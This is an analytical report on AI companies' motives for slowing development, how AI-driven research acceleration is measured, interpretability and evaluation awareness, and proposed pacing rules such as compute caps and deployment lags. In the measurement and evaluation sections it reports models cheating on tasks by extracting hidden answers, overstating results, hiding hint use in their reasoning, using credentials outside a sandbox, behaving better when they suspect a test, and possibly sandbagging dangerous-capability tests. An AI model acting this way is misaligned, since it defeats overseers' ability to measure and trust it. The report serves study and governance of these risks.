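In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain. He meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into writing rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

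Critics repeated the charge in June, when Anthropic asked for a joint way to pause. The researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" and "perfectly timed for the IPO", according to The Executive Brief. The economist Luis Garicano suspected that competition from open-weight models was a motive, since they threaten the profits of companies that sell access to closed ones. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that Anthropic was a front-runner in the race it wanted a way to slow.

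A joint slowdown could be profitable even without new rules against small competitors. Developers replace expensive models quickly because their rivals do. If they all waited, each could sell its current model for longer and spend less on the next one. A developer's willingness to slow down if its rivals do too is therefore weak evidence of moral concern.

But pacing is an odd way to protect a lead, because smaller companies and Chinese developers would have time to catch up if only the leaders slowed down. A leader hoping to profit would also want a way to hold back the companies behind it. Amodei does want to keep American export controls on chips for China. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and the controls would also protect Anthropic's business, so his support for them fits either explanation.

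Rules on small companies are a better test of the charge that Anthropic supports regulation to protect incumbents. Amodei says that Anthropic has tried to spare small companies, and points to state laws that apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether such thresholds free them from the burden. A small company that the law exempts may still have to produce the same safety paperwork if a large customer demands it. The concern that the rules favor incumbents is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't show that Anthropic supports them for that reason.

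The companies have diverted some resources to monitoring and security. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models, and says that its security work caused "great cost and delays" to research. Anthropic has moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, according to Fortune (2026).

Self-interest also explains part of this spending. Stolen weights would be a disaster for Anthropic's business, and agents that attack other companies could expose OpenAI to lawsuits and drive away customers. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Several senior safety staff had already left.

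OpenAI had another possible reason to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra used so much compute in September that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing training, because it can use the same chips to serve paying customers. The shortage makes the training pauses look like a smaller sacrifice, though it doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1.

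The timing of Anthropic's delay is also ambiguous. Amodei announced it 11 days after the company's shares began trading (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The announcement came too late to help sell shares in the offering, which counts against treating it as advertising, but it also came too late to put buyers off.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, though another investor found them credible. Those who objected evidently thought the warnings were bad for business. They would have had little reason to complain if fear were simply good marketing.

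Anthropic also held back at least once before it had much of a business to protect. It had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI started that race in November by releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic's decision looks sincere, and the company probably gave up a large early advantage, but the decision delayed the race by only a few months.

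AI companies therefore don't seem to be motivated only by self-protection. That motive helps explain why they prefer joint action and rules that fit their existing practices, but it is a weaker explanation for a company withholding a model or accepting a delay alone. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, thinks that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. This mixed account fits the record better than attributing everything to conscience or everything to self-interest.

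### What would separate sincerity from strategy?

A company worried about catastrophe can still prefer the precautions that help its business, so the most informative cases are those where safety and profit require different choices.

If a company had a clear lead, plenty of compute and a finished model that customers wanted, but held the model back without a recent scandal or legal order, self-interest would be a poor explanation. A delay after a public security failure is weaker evidence of ethical restraint, since even a company with no ethical concerns might need to reassure its customers.

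Outsiders also need to know what a developer would have done without the delay. A developer could give embedded evaluators its training schedule and compute budget before deciding on a delay. The evaluators could then check whether the delay was longer than an ordinary gap between training runs, and whether the chips went to safety research or to improving another model. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Their confirmation that the November run was ready to start, and that the spare compute did not simply go to capability research, would be stronger evidence than another essay.

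It would help if developers published their release standards before testing their models. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 had fallen short, but a company can pass a later model by lowering the standard. If OpenAI published its threshold and both models' results, outside researchers could tell whether GPT-6.2 was safer or OpenAI had become more willing to accept the risk.

A company's lobbying matters more than its general support for regulation. Rules that limit the largest developers' own research, or leave them liable for harm, would burden incumbents more than rules that fall mostly on newcomers. Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws. If Anthropic's lobbyists supported a bill that shielded compliant companies from liability and blocked stricter state laws, that would be better evidence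 of the company's priorities than his essay.

Anthropic has offered to slow down if others verifiably do the same, but the offer has not had a proper test. Anthropic did not announce a matching pause when OpenAI slowed down in August, but it could reasonably say that nobody had verified what OpenAI was doing. Anthropic will no longer have that excuse once evaluators can confirm a rival's pause.

Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January. If it publishes the security and alignment standard beforehand, outsiders can judge whether it started because the safeguards were ready or because six weeks had passed.

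## Can people still measure and understand how fast AI is improving?

A promise to slow AI development by a given amount only makes sense if someone knows how fast it was going. In late 2026, people could still measure that speed roughly, though AI companies held the best evidence. People had predicted the speed poorly, and they could explain only small parts of what the resulting models do.

### Task lengths and capability indices

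METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can finish, a method it described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It times skilled people on a range of software and reasoning tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes, but it fails half of such tasks, so it could not simply replace a person for a day and a half of work.

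The horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. It doubled about every five months over that period.

METR is running out of tasks hard enough for newer models. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test has few very long tasks, and that METR has only estimated how long a person would take on many of them.

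Newer models also cheat. In June METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was detected and counted. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research group Epoch AI, relies less on any single test. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, choosing the values so that 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))) comes as close as possible to the models' scores. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, and add harder benchmarks once every model passes the old ones. But a point on the index has no natural meaning. If a company improves "twice as fast", its models gain twice as many points a month, which may or may not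 make them twice as useful.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), of Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra when people graded the work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

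### Inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at how AI affects AI research. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

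METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

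When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later improvement look too fast, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without people, but researchers described "signs of life".

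Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) also points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models, and not at unreleased ones, could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. Even well-informed outsiders underestimated the speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

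The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Because the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, no measurement can separate 1.97 from 2. Anthropic currently makes the judgement, so it in effect decides whether it has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its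 early-warning threshold.

### Why other tests give different answers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on agents, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

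These rates don't convert easily into a speed. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also choose what to delegate. As agents improve, researchers give them harder work, which holds the success rate down, but they also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which pushes it up.

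Staff estimates are higher and less reliable. In March, Anthropic polled 130 research employees, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately. METR had seen this inaccuracy in a 2025 randomised trial, in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed it sped them up. METR has struggled to repeat the trial because programmers now expect so much from AI that some avoid work they might have to do without it. METR (2026) therefore thinks its newer estimate is probably a lower bound on the speedup from AI.

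*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) isolates one research skill, choosing experiments. In each of eight open-ended tasks, a model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. The model can use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Its score depends on how much computing it needs to match the best attempt by a human expert. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5, though the confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 means the model's advantage could be much smaller.

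By this measure, the best models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores followed the old trend, doubling every 14.6 months. This may be because extra compute helps less and less towards the end of a task. A model that finishes slightly ahead may then have saved a lot of compute, so a modest gain in results looks like a large gain in efficiency.

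*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The paper's technique has an AI learn from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique, so they were not inventing it. The test used only one human invention, and models might do better against a less impressive one.

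Models also struggle to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety proposals, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with their preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree about 77% of the time. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

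| Evidence | What people supplied | What AI supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Goals, judgement and part of the work | The rest of the work | Progress about twice as fast |
| OpenAI, October | A task of two to four hours | The finished task | 46% success |
| Sherburn | A research problem | Experiments and conclusions | 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert |
| Owen and Bye | A goal | A new method | At most 15% of the human gain |
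| Baig and colleagues | Two proposals | A choice between them | 60% agreement, against 77% for people |

The division of labour between researchers and AI resolves most of the disagreement. AI does well when someone has defined the problem and badly when it has to find a new idea or decide what matters. A company with good researchers can rely on them for both, so Anthropic could double its pace with models that cannot invent much on their own.

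### Could the acceleration run away?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied effective research labour by much more than two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Since compute is growing no faster than before, the whole acceleration must come from algorithms. Cotra thinks they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they used to, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of this is due to AI. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have increased 4 to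 9 times for research to go 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the estimate to roughly 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

Whether such a speed-up leads to further speed-ups depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. By the square-root rule, research then goes 1.41 times as fast. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.3 times as much research as the last one, it takes 92% as long (1.3 divided by 1.41), and the one after that takes even less time. If it takes 1.6 times as much research, it takes 113% as long and the acceleration fades.

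Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take this finding largely on trust.

The main objection is that labour cannot replace chips indefinitely. Under the square-root rule, a hundredfold increase in labour always makes research ten times as fast. But if every promising idea needs a large experiment, the extra researchers will mostly wait for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four AI developers between 2014 and 2024. Labour could replace compute in one version of their model but not in another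 that accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, so the historical data are evidently too limited to settle the question.

Amdahl's law sets another limit, since some work has to happen in order. A company that takes six months to develop each model, including a two-month training run it cannot shorten, can become at most three times as fast. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the work that is hardest to automate, and compute may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

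Better research judgement would loosen both limits, because a model that chooses experiments well gets more from each chip and wastes fewer training runs. The TasteVal result therefore matters more to this dispute than the amount of code that agents write.

2026 may also have been an unusually good year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicted a slower pace once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of compute and could no longer grow so quickly. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. METR's report that the faster pace has lasted about a year makes a brief spike less likely. I think the evidence for acceleration is now good, but the evidence for runaway acceleration is still weak, because one doubling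 of the pace cannot show whether the next will come sooner.

### How the forecasts fared

Forecasts made in 2025 mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that before August.

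Todd expected faster progress than most, but predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March that felt much too low to her.

Forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Previously, the contributor with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The contributors now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

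These errors mostly point the same way, so a forecaster could have done better by expecting everything sooner, but that doesn't make the new dates reliable. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate of how much AI had sped up research at one company, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's report on Anthropic moved many people towards earlier dates. When forecasters revise together after reading the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. The expected date can also move by more than a year in a single update, which is awkward for a government planning legislation.

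### Reading the inside of a model

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A model's network contains units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from other units and passes on a result. For years, most researchers thought single neurons were too muddled to interpret, because a model seemed to store more concepts than it had neurons. One neuron might respond to both legal language and the colour green. Researchers therefore trained a second network to translate neuron activity into a longer list of separate concepts. This translation loses some information, and the concepts on the list may not be the ones the model uses.

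Two findings suggest that neurons are easier to read than that. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if their positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

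If the same is true of the largest models, researchers could inspect them without relying so much on translation. But a list of what each part does would not explain how the whole model works. A decision to deceive someone, for example, might involve thousands of neurons that each do something harmless.

Researchers can sometimes trace how a model's parts work together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers followed a model as it added 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one. The researchers got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Such work can show that a mechanism exists, but it cannot yet rule out harmful mechanisms that the researchers missed.

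Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than their neurons. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many instances of cheating.

The written reasoning is useful evidence but not a complete record. In another Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about a quarter of the time. Developers can also make this evidence less reliable by penalising suspicious reasoning during training, because a model may learn to omit such reasoning and still misbehave.

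### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes almost every measurement of how safely models behave less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

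A model can mention that it might be in a test without believing it, and it may behave the same way either way. But suppose a model misbehaves 3% of the time unless it suspects a test, in which case it never does. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test runs, it could misbehave in only the other 40, and the testers would see about one case. They would report a rate of around 0.1%, about 25 times too low.

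Good test results are hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running AI), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. The improvement may well be real, but Anthropic says the suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

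Interpretability can partly address the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers found internal activity linked to recognising a test and suppressed it, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. They could suppress only the signs of awareness they had found. More realistic tests would also help, but the most realistic scenarios come from real use, where misbehaviour may already cause real harm.

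### Measurements that would help

People would need several kinds of measurement to track how fast AI is improving. A few exist, but some of the most informative are private or missing.

| Measurement | Does it exist in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| A capability index that covers unreleased models | Partly. The public index covers released models, and METR has seen Anthropic's internal scores |
| Time horizons for tasks lasting days or weeks | Partly, with very wide margins of error |
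| The speed of research with and without AI, from controlled trials | Partly. METR's trials miss much of the work where AI helps most |
| The share of research that AI completes unaided, by a common definition | No. OpenAI publishes figures by its own method |
| Tests of whether AI can invent methods and choose good questions | Yes, but they are small and new |
| The division of compute between capability research, safety research and customers, checked by outsiders | No |
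| A regular public scoring of forecasts | Partly, through the work of individuals such as Todd |
| Safety tests that a model cannot tell apart from real use | No |
| An explanation of why a model made an important decision | Only in fragments |

How companies divide their compute looks like the easiest gap to fill, because they already keep the figures. OpenAI, for example, was able to report that the share of its chips going to one class of model fell by 59.2% in one week in August. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

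## How could the pace of AI research be limited, and how much time would that buy?

The AI Futures Project most wants to limit how AI companies divide their compute, which METR never finished checking at Anthropic. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share that goes to making AI more capable. Other proposals would delay the use of each new model in research, allow capabilities to advance only when there is evidence of safety, or restrict training runs. As late as November, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice. By early December, forecasters had estimated how much time three of these four mechanisms would buy.

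### A cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean's cap on research compute is 15%. The remaining chips go to customers, safety research and monitoring, so the company can still earn money from most of them.

To show that it is within the cap, a company first logs every job on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used and how many chip-hours it took. It converts the chip-hours from different kinds of chip into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else. Capability research includes training, experiments on algorithms, producing training data and running AI agents that help with any of these. It also includes safety work that makes models more capable. The company then publishes the share of compute each category used, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks the figures. Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, which uses hypothetical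 figures, puts 64% of compute into capability research, 19% into serving customers and 4% into other research.

A company could cheat by hiding chips or mislabelling the work its chips do. It might, for instance, rent chips through another firm or pay a startup to do the research. Auditors could look for hidden chips by comparing the logs with purchases and electricity bills. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* points out that compute is easy to measure, such as by the number of operations a chip can perform each second.

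Mislabelling capability research as other work is harder to catch. In supplements published with the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest describing about 30 projects chosen at random from outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that pool went to capability research, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would be only 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the mislabelled project.

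Work for customers can also contribute to research, because a company can train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid this and would also stop companies from buying AI-generated data from outside. But some customers have agreements that their conversations will not be stored, so auditors would have no transcripts of them to read.

Dean and Larsen concede that a real slowdown would create more pressure to cheat than their basic method could withstand. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. They also want the figures to appear in financial disclosures, where a false statement carries legal liability, partly because executives would then want to be sure their staff weren't misleading them.

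### What a smaller share does to the pace

Suppose a cap makes a company cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 15%, while its total compute stays the same. Research would then have about 23% of its former compute. If the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power *a*, progress that used to take a year would take 12 ÷ (15/64)ᵃ months.

| Exponent *a* | Speed after the cut | Time for what was a year's progress |
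|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 17 months |
| 0.45 | 52% | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 48% | 25 months |
| 1 | 23% | 51 months |

An exponent of 0.5 applies to chips the square-root rule that Cotra used for research labour. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress varies with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. An exponent of 0.25 would fit if researchers learn a lot from small experiments. The last row applies Greenblatt's formula to the case where AI does all the research. The AI researchers then run on the same chips as their experiments, so a cap reduces both labour and experiment compute, and the two exponents add up to 1.

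Errors in the accounts matter more when the cap is tight. If Dean and Larsen's 6% means 6% of all the company's compute, a declared share of 15% could really be 21%. At an exponent of 0.5, a year's progress would then take 21 months instead of 25.

A percentage cap also loosens as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute tripled every year, then after about 16 months a 15% cap would allow as many chips for research as the old 64% did. One way to avoid this is to cap research at a fixed amount of compute. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting research to 10% of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026, or even to zero.

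*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model to conclude that if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can handle. A time horizon that had doubled every five months would then double every ten. But the model assumes that AI cannot drive runaway improvement through better software alone, the scenario that most supporters of pacing worry about.

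Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking chips for safety research from customers with taking them from capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, extra safety research early on, using chips taken from customers, cuts it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point, so the risk remains high either way. However, the regulator in Gan's model has to meet a deadline for every capability milestone, so the model doesn't test caps that would delay progress beyond those deadlines.

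### A waiting period for new models

During a waiting period, which some authors call a deployment lag, researchers continue to use older models in their work. Amodei proposes an initial period of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and would let an agency extend it. The AI Futures Project has suggested nine months, and Westover six.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Californian bill would define the rule. During the waiting period, a developer could continue training the model, test it, sell it and use it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to substantially improve training methods. The period would start at the last change to the model's weights, so a developer that kept adjusting a model would presumably have to keep waiting.

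Auditors would need to know when each model last changed and what the company's staff and agents used it for. Under Dean and Larsen's logging system, the record of an AI agent's work links to the research jobs it launched, so an auditor could trace an experiment back to the model that started it. A company could still call capability research "safety testing", or claim that a new model is not much better than the old one. It might also let a startup do research with the new model and then acquire the results, in which case the research would not appear in the company's own logs.

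The bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, which Lifland and colleagues consider its biggest loophole. Algorithms improve so quickly that a new model below that threshold can probably outperform a several-month-old model trained with more operations. A company could therefore comply with the waiting period and still use a better research assistant than the rule is meant to allow.

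How much a waiting period slows research depends on how fast the models are improving. If new models double the speed of research every six months, a 60-day-old model is about a third of a doubling behind, so research runs at 79% of full speed. If the speed doubled every month, the same wait would initially hold research to about a quarter of full speed.

People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should therefore expect this rule to burden companies fairly little. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* accepts that AI is moving towards full automation of AI research, but finds it less clear how much this will speed up capabilities. If the speedup is slight, an older model is nearly as good as a newer one.

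The AI Futures Project sees two further benefits in the rule. The public could often use a model before the model began helping to build its successor, so society would learn about its abilities earlier. The rule would also delay the point at which a model might be able to sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals.

### Progress that depends on safety evidence

A third kind of rule lets capabilities advance only when the developer can make an adequate safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The developer presents it to outside auditors before deploying a model. If the auditors find it unconvincing, development stops until the developer answers their objections.

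The AI Futures Project has proposed a version that caps each company's estimated risk of causing an existential catastrophe over a given period. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk, and the company would have to keep their weighted average below a ceiling, for example about 1% a month. Three companies that each ran this risk would together reach a 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. The project calls this ceiling "enormously high", but in the same example racing at full speed carries a 75% risk.

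This kind of rule rewards precautions that a compute cap doesn't reward. A company could satisfy the assessors by using a safer but much less efficient algorithm, or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. Under a cap, it would have to slow down just as much whether or not it took these precautions.

Risk would be difficult to measure because the measurement would depend on auditors' judgement. A company might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or press auditors to accept a weak safety argument. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by searching the company's research records. A mistaken argument that the company sincerely believes is harder to expose, and the first clear evidence of the mistake might be an accident.

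Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on opinion while companies and governments pressed them to approve, so companies would probably carry on, now with official approval. He adds that this kind of rule would give companies a reason to avoid tests in which a model might behave badly. It would also do nothing to prevent the theft of algorithms from a company that never deployed a dangerous model.

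IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and people to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. This would avoid slowing research that may prove harmless, but the government would have to choose the thresholds correctly.

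How much time these rules would buy depends on how readily assessors accept arguments. The rules would cause no delay if assessors accepted every argument, but might stop development for years if they accepted none.

### Limits on training runs

Governments could also forbid training runs above a certain size, or require companies to wait before starting them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that regulators can use training compute as a rough proxy for a system's risk. Training compute is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations in a run. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

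A company could evade a limit by splitting one run into several, training in an undeclared data centre, or leaving some stages of training out of its count. Auditors might notice chip-hours that match no logged job, or a model much stronger than the declared run should have produced. However, a better algorithm could also explain the stronger model.

Better algorithms also weaken the limit over time. Lifland warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that delaying only the training runs builds up a "software overhang", a stock of improvements that a company has discovered but not yet used. The company can use them all at once when its next run starts, and rivals could steal them while it waits.

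AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to a later burst of progress only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and progress can then catch up with where it would have been. Raising the limit gradually would make a sudden jump in compute less likely, and restricting research as well would make catching up less likely.

### Where the estimates come from

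The available estimates of time gained come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model. Lifland gives most of them in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

| Limit | Main assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% research compute cap | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
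| 14-day waiting period | Companies keep to it throughout the period of fast progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

In the model, much as in Cotra's estimate, better AI adds to research labour and so speeds up the improvement of algorithms, but each further improvement is harder to find. To estimate a delay, the forecasters run the model with and without a limit and compare when AI reaches a milestone. A cap reduces the chips available for research, while a waiting period makes research rely on older AI systems. Nobody knows the right value for many parameters, so they repeat the comparison over a wide range of values and report the median.

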